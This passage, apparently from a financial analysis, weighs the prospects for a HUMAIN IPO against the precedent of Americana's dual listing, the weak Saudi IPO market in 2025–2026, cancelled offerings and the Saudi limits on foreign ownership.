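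Americana Restaurants, which runs KFC and Pizza Hut branches across the Middle East, successfully listed in both Riyadh and Abu Dhabi in December 2022. The listing followed a rule change that let foreign companies onto the Saudi main market, as Baker McKenzie's *Quick Summary* explains. Its main owners, including PIF, sold 30% of the company for about $1.8 billion, and investors placed orders for many times that amount. PIF therefore has experience of selling one company's shares at a single price through two exchanges with separate regulators.

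Still, the two regulators were in neighbouring countries and had similar rules, both currencies were pegged to the dollar, and Americana was a profitable business that was easy to understand. Existing owners sold all the shares, so the company raised no money. Few companies followed its example, and Batic's *Guidelines for Foreign Company Offerings and Listings Released by Saudi Exchange*, written after the end of 2023, still described Americana as the exchange's only dual listing. Americana was also a foreign company listing in Riyadh, whereas HUMAIN would be a Saudi company listing abroad.

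That difference may help HUMAIN at home. In May 2026 the CMA's chairman, Mohammed Al-Kuwaiz, said the authority now prioritized listings by Saudi companies over dual listings by foreign ones, according to Annahar's *Saudi Capital Authority shifts focus toward local listings on Tadawul* (2026). He cited the growing number of Saudi companies that want to go public.

### The Saudi market for new shares in 2026

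The Saudi market was already weakening before the Iran war. The average value of daily trading on the Saudi Exchange fell 30.6% in 2025, Arab News reported. By the end of September, the main index had lost 4.8% since January, the worst performance among the region's exchanges. EY blamed the slow recovery of oil prices and the resulting strain on the government's budget for large projects.

Saudi Arabia's eight IPOs in the third quarter of 2025, three of them on the main market, raised only $637 million in total. The largest, by the property company Dar Al Majed, raised $336 million, and its shares were 9% below the offer price by the end of the month. HUMAIN's smallest plausible offering with a 30% float would be almost seven times as large.

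The war that began in late February 2026 made investors more cautious. Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel to nearly $120 at its peak, according to PwC's *TransAct Middle East* (2026), and several companies deferred planned listings. Expensive oil helps Aramco pay for HUMAIN's construction, but it didn't make foreign buyers more willing to take risks. PwC estimates that the number of takeovers and investments from outside the region fell about 19% in the first half of the year.

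Full-year IPO totals for 2026 are not out yet, but two cancelled Saudi offerings give an idea of the market. The property developer Arabian Dyar shelved a listing that it had hoped would value it at 16 billion riyals ($4.3 billion), according to Zawya's *Arabian Dyar shelves Tadawul IPO plans for now amid weak market sentiment*. That is less than the lowest value Aramco's purchase implies for HUMAIN. The contractor Mutlaq Al Ghowairi withdrew after book-building, Zawya's *Mutlaq Al-Ghowairi Contracting scraps IPO after book-building phase* reported. It had seen investors' orders by then, so the price or the demand probably disappointed its owners.

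Zawya's *IPO momentum in GCC hinges on post-summer market conditions* lists Dubai Investment Parks among the delayed offerings, so the problem extended beyond Saudi Arabia. In June, however, three Saudi industrial companies were still preparing to list, some of them by the end of the year, according to Arab News' *Three industrial companies planning to list on the Saudi stock market* (2026). The market has nearly two years to recover before HUMAIN could list. Peace alone may not be enough, though, because low trading and cuts to state projects were hurting the market before the war.

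Foreign buyers could make up for some of the weakness at home. Since 1 February 2026, any foreign investor has been able to buy main-market shares directly, without first qualifying as a large institution. The Capital Market Authority's *The CMA Opens the Capital Market to All Categories of Foreign Investors* (2026) presents this as a step towards an international market. According to Latham & Watkins' *Saudi CMA Broadens Main Market Access for Foreign Investors*, a foreigner living outside the country can still own no more than 10% of a listed company, and all foreigners together no more than 49%. Neither limit applies to strategic investors.

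The 49% limit would not restrict a normal IPO, even if foreigners bought the whole 30% float. It would prevent ordinary foreign shareholders from gaining a majority, so HUMAIN could become American-owned only through a strategic investor.

The opening of the Saudi market to foreign investors also weakens the case for a New York listing, because American funds could buy HUMAIN's shares in Riyadh. When Aramco sold more than $11 billion of additional shares there in June 2024, investors outside the kingdom bought most of the shares allotted to institutions. A New York listing would still reach funds that can't or won't hold shares in riyals, and analysts who already follow companies like CoreWeave. HUMAIN would have to decide whether those funds would pay enough extra to justify American audits, disclosure and the risk of lawsuits.
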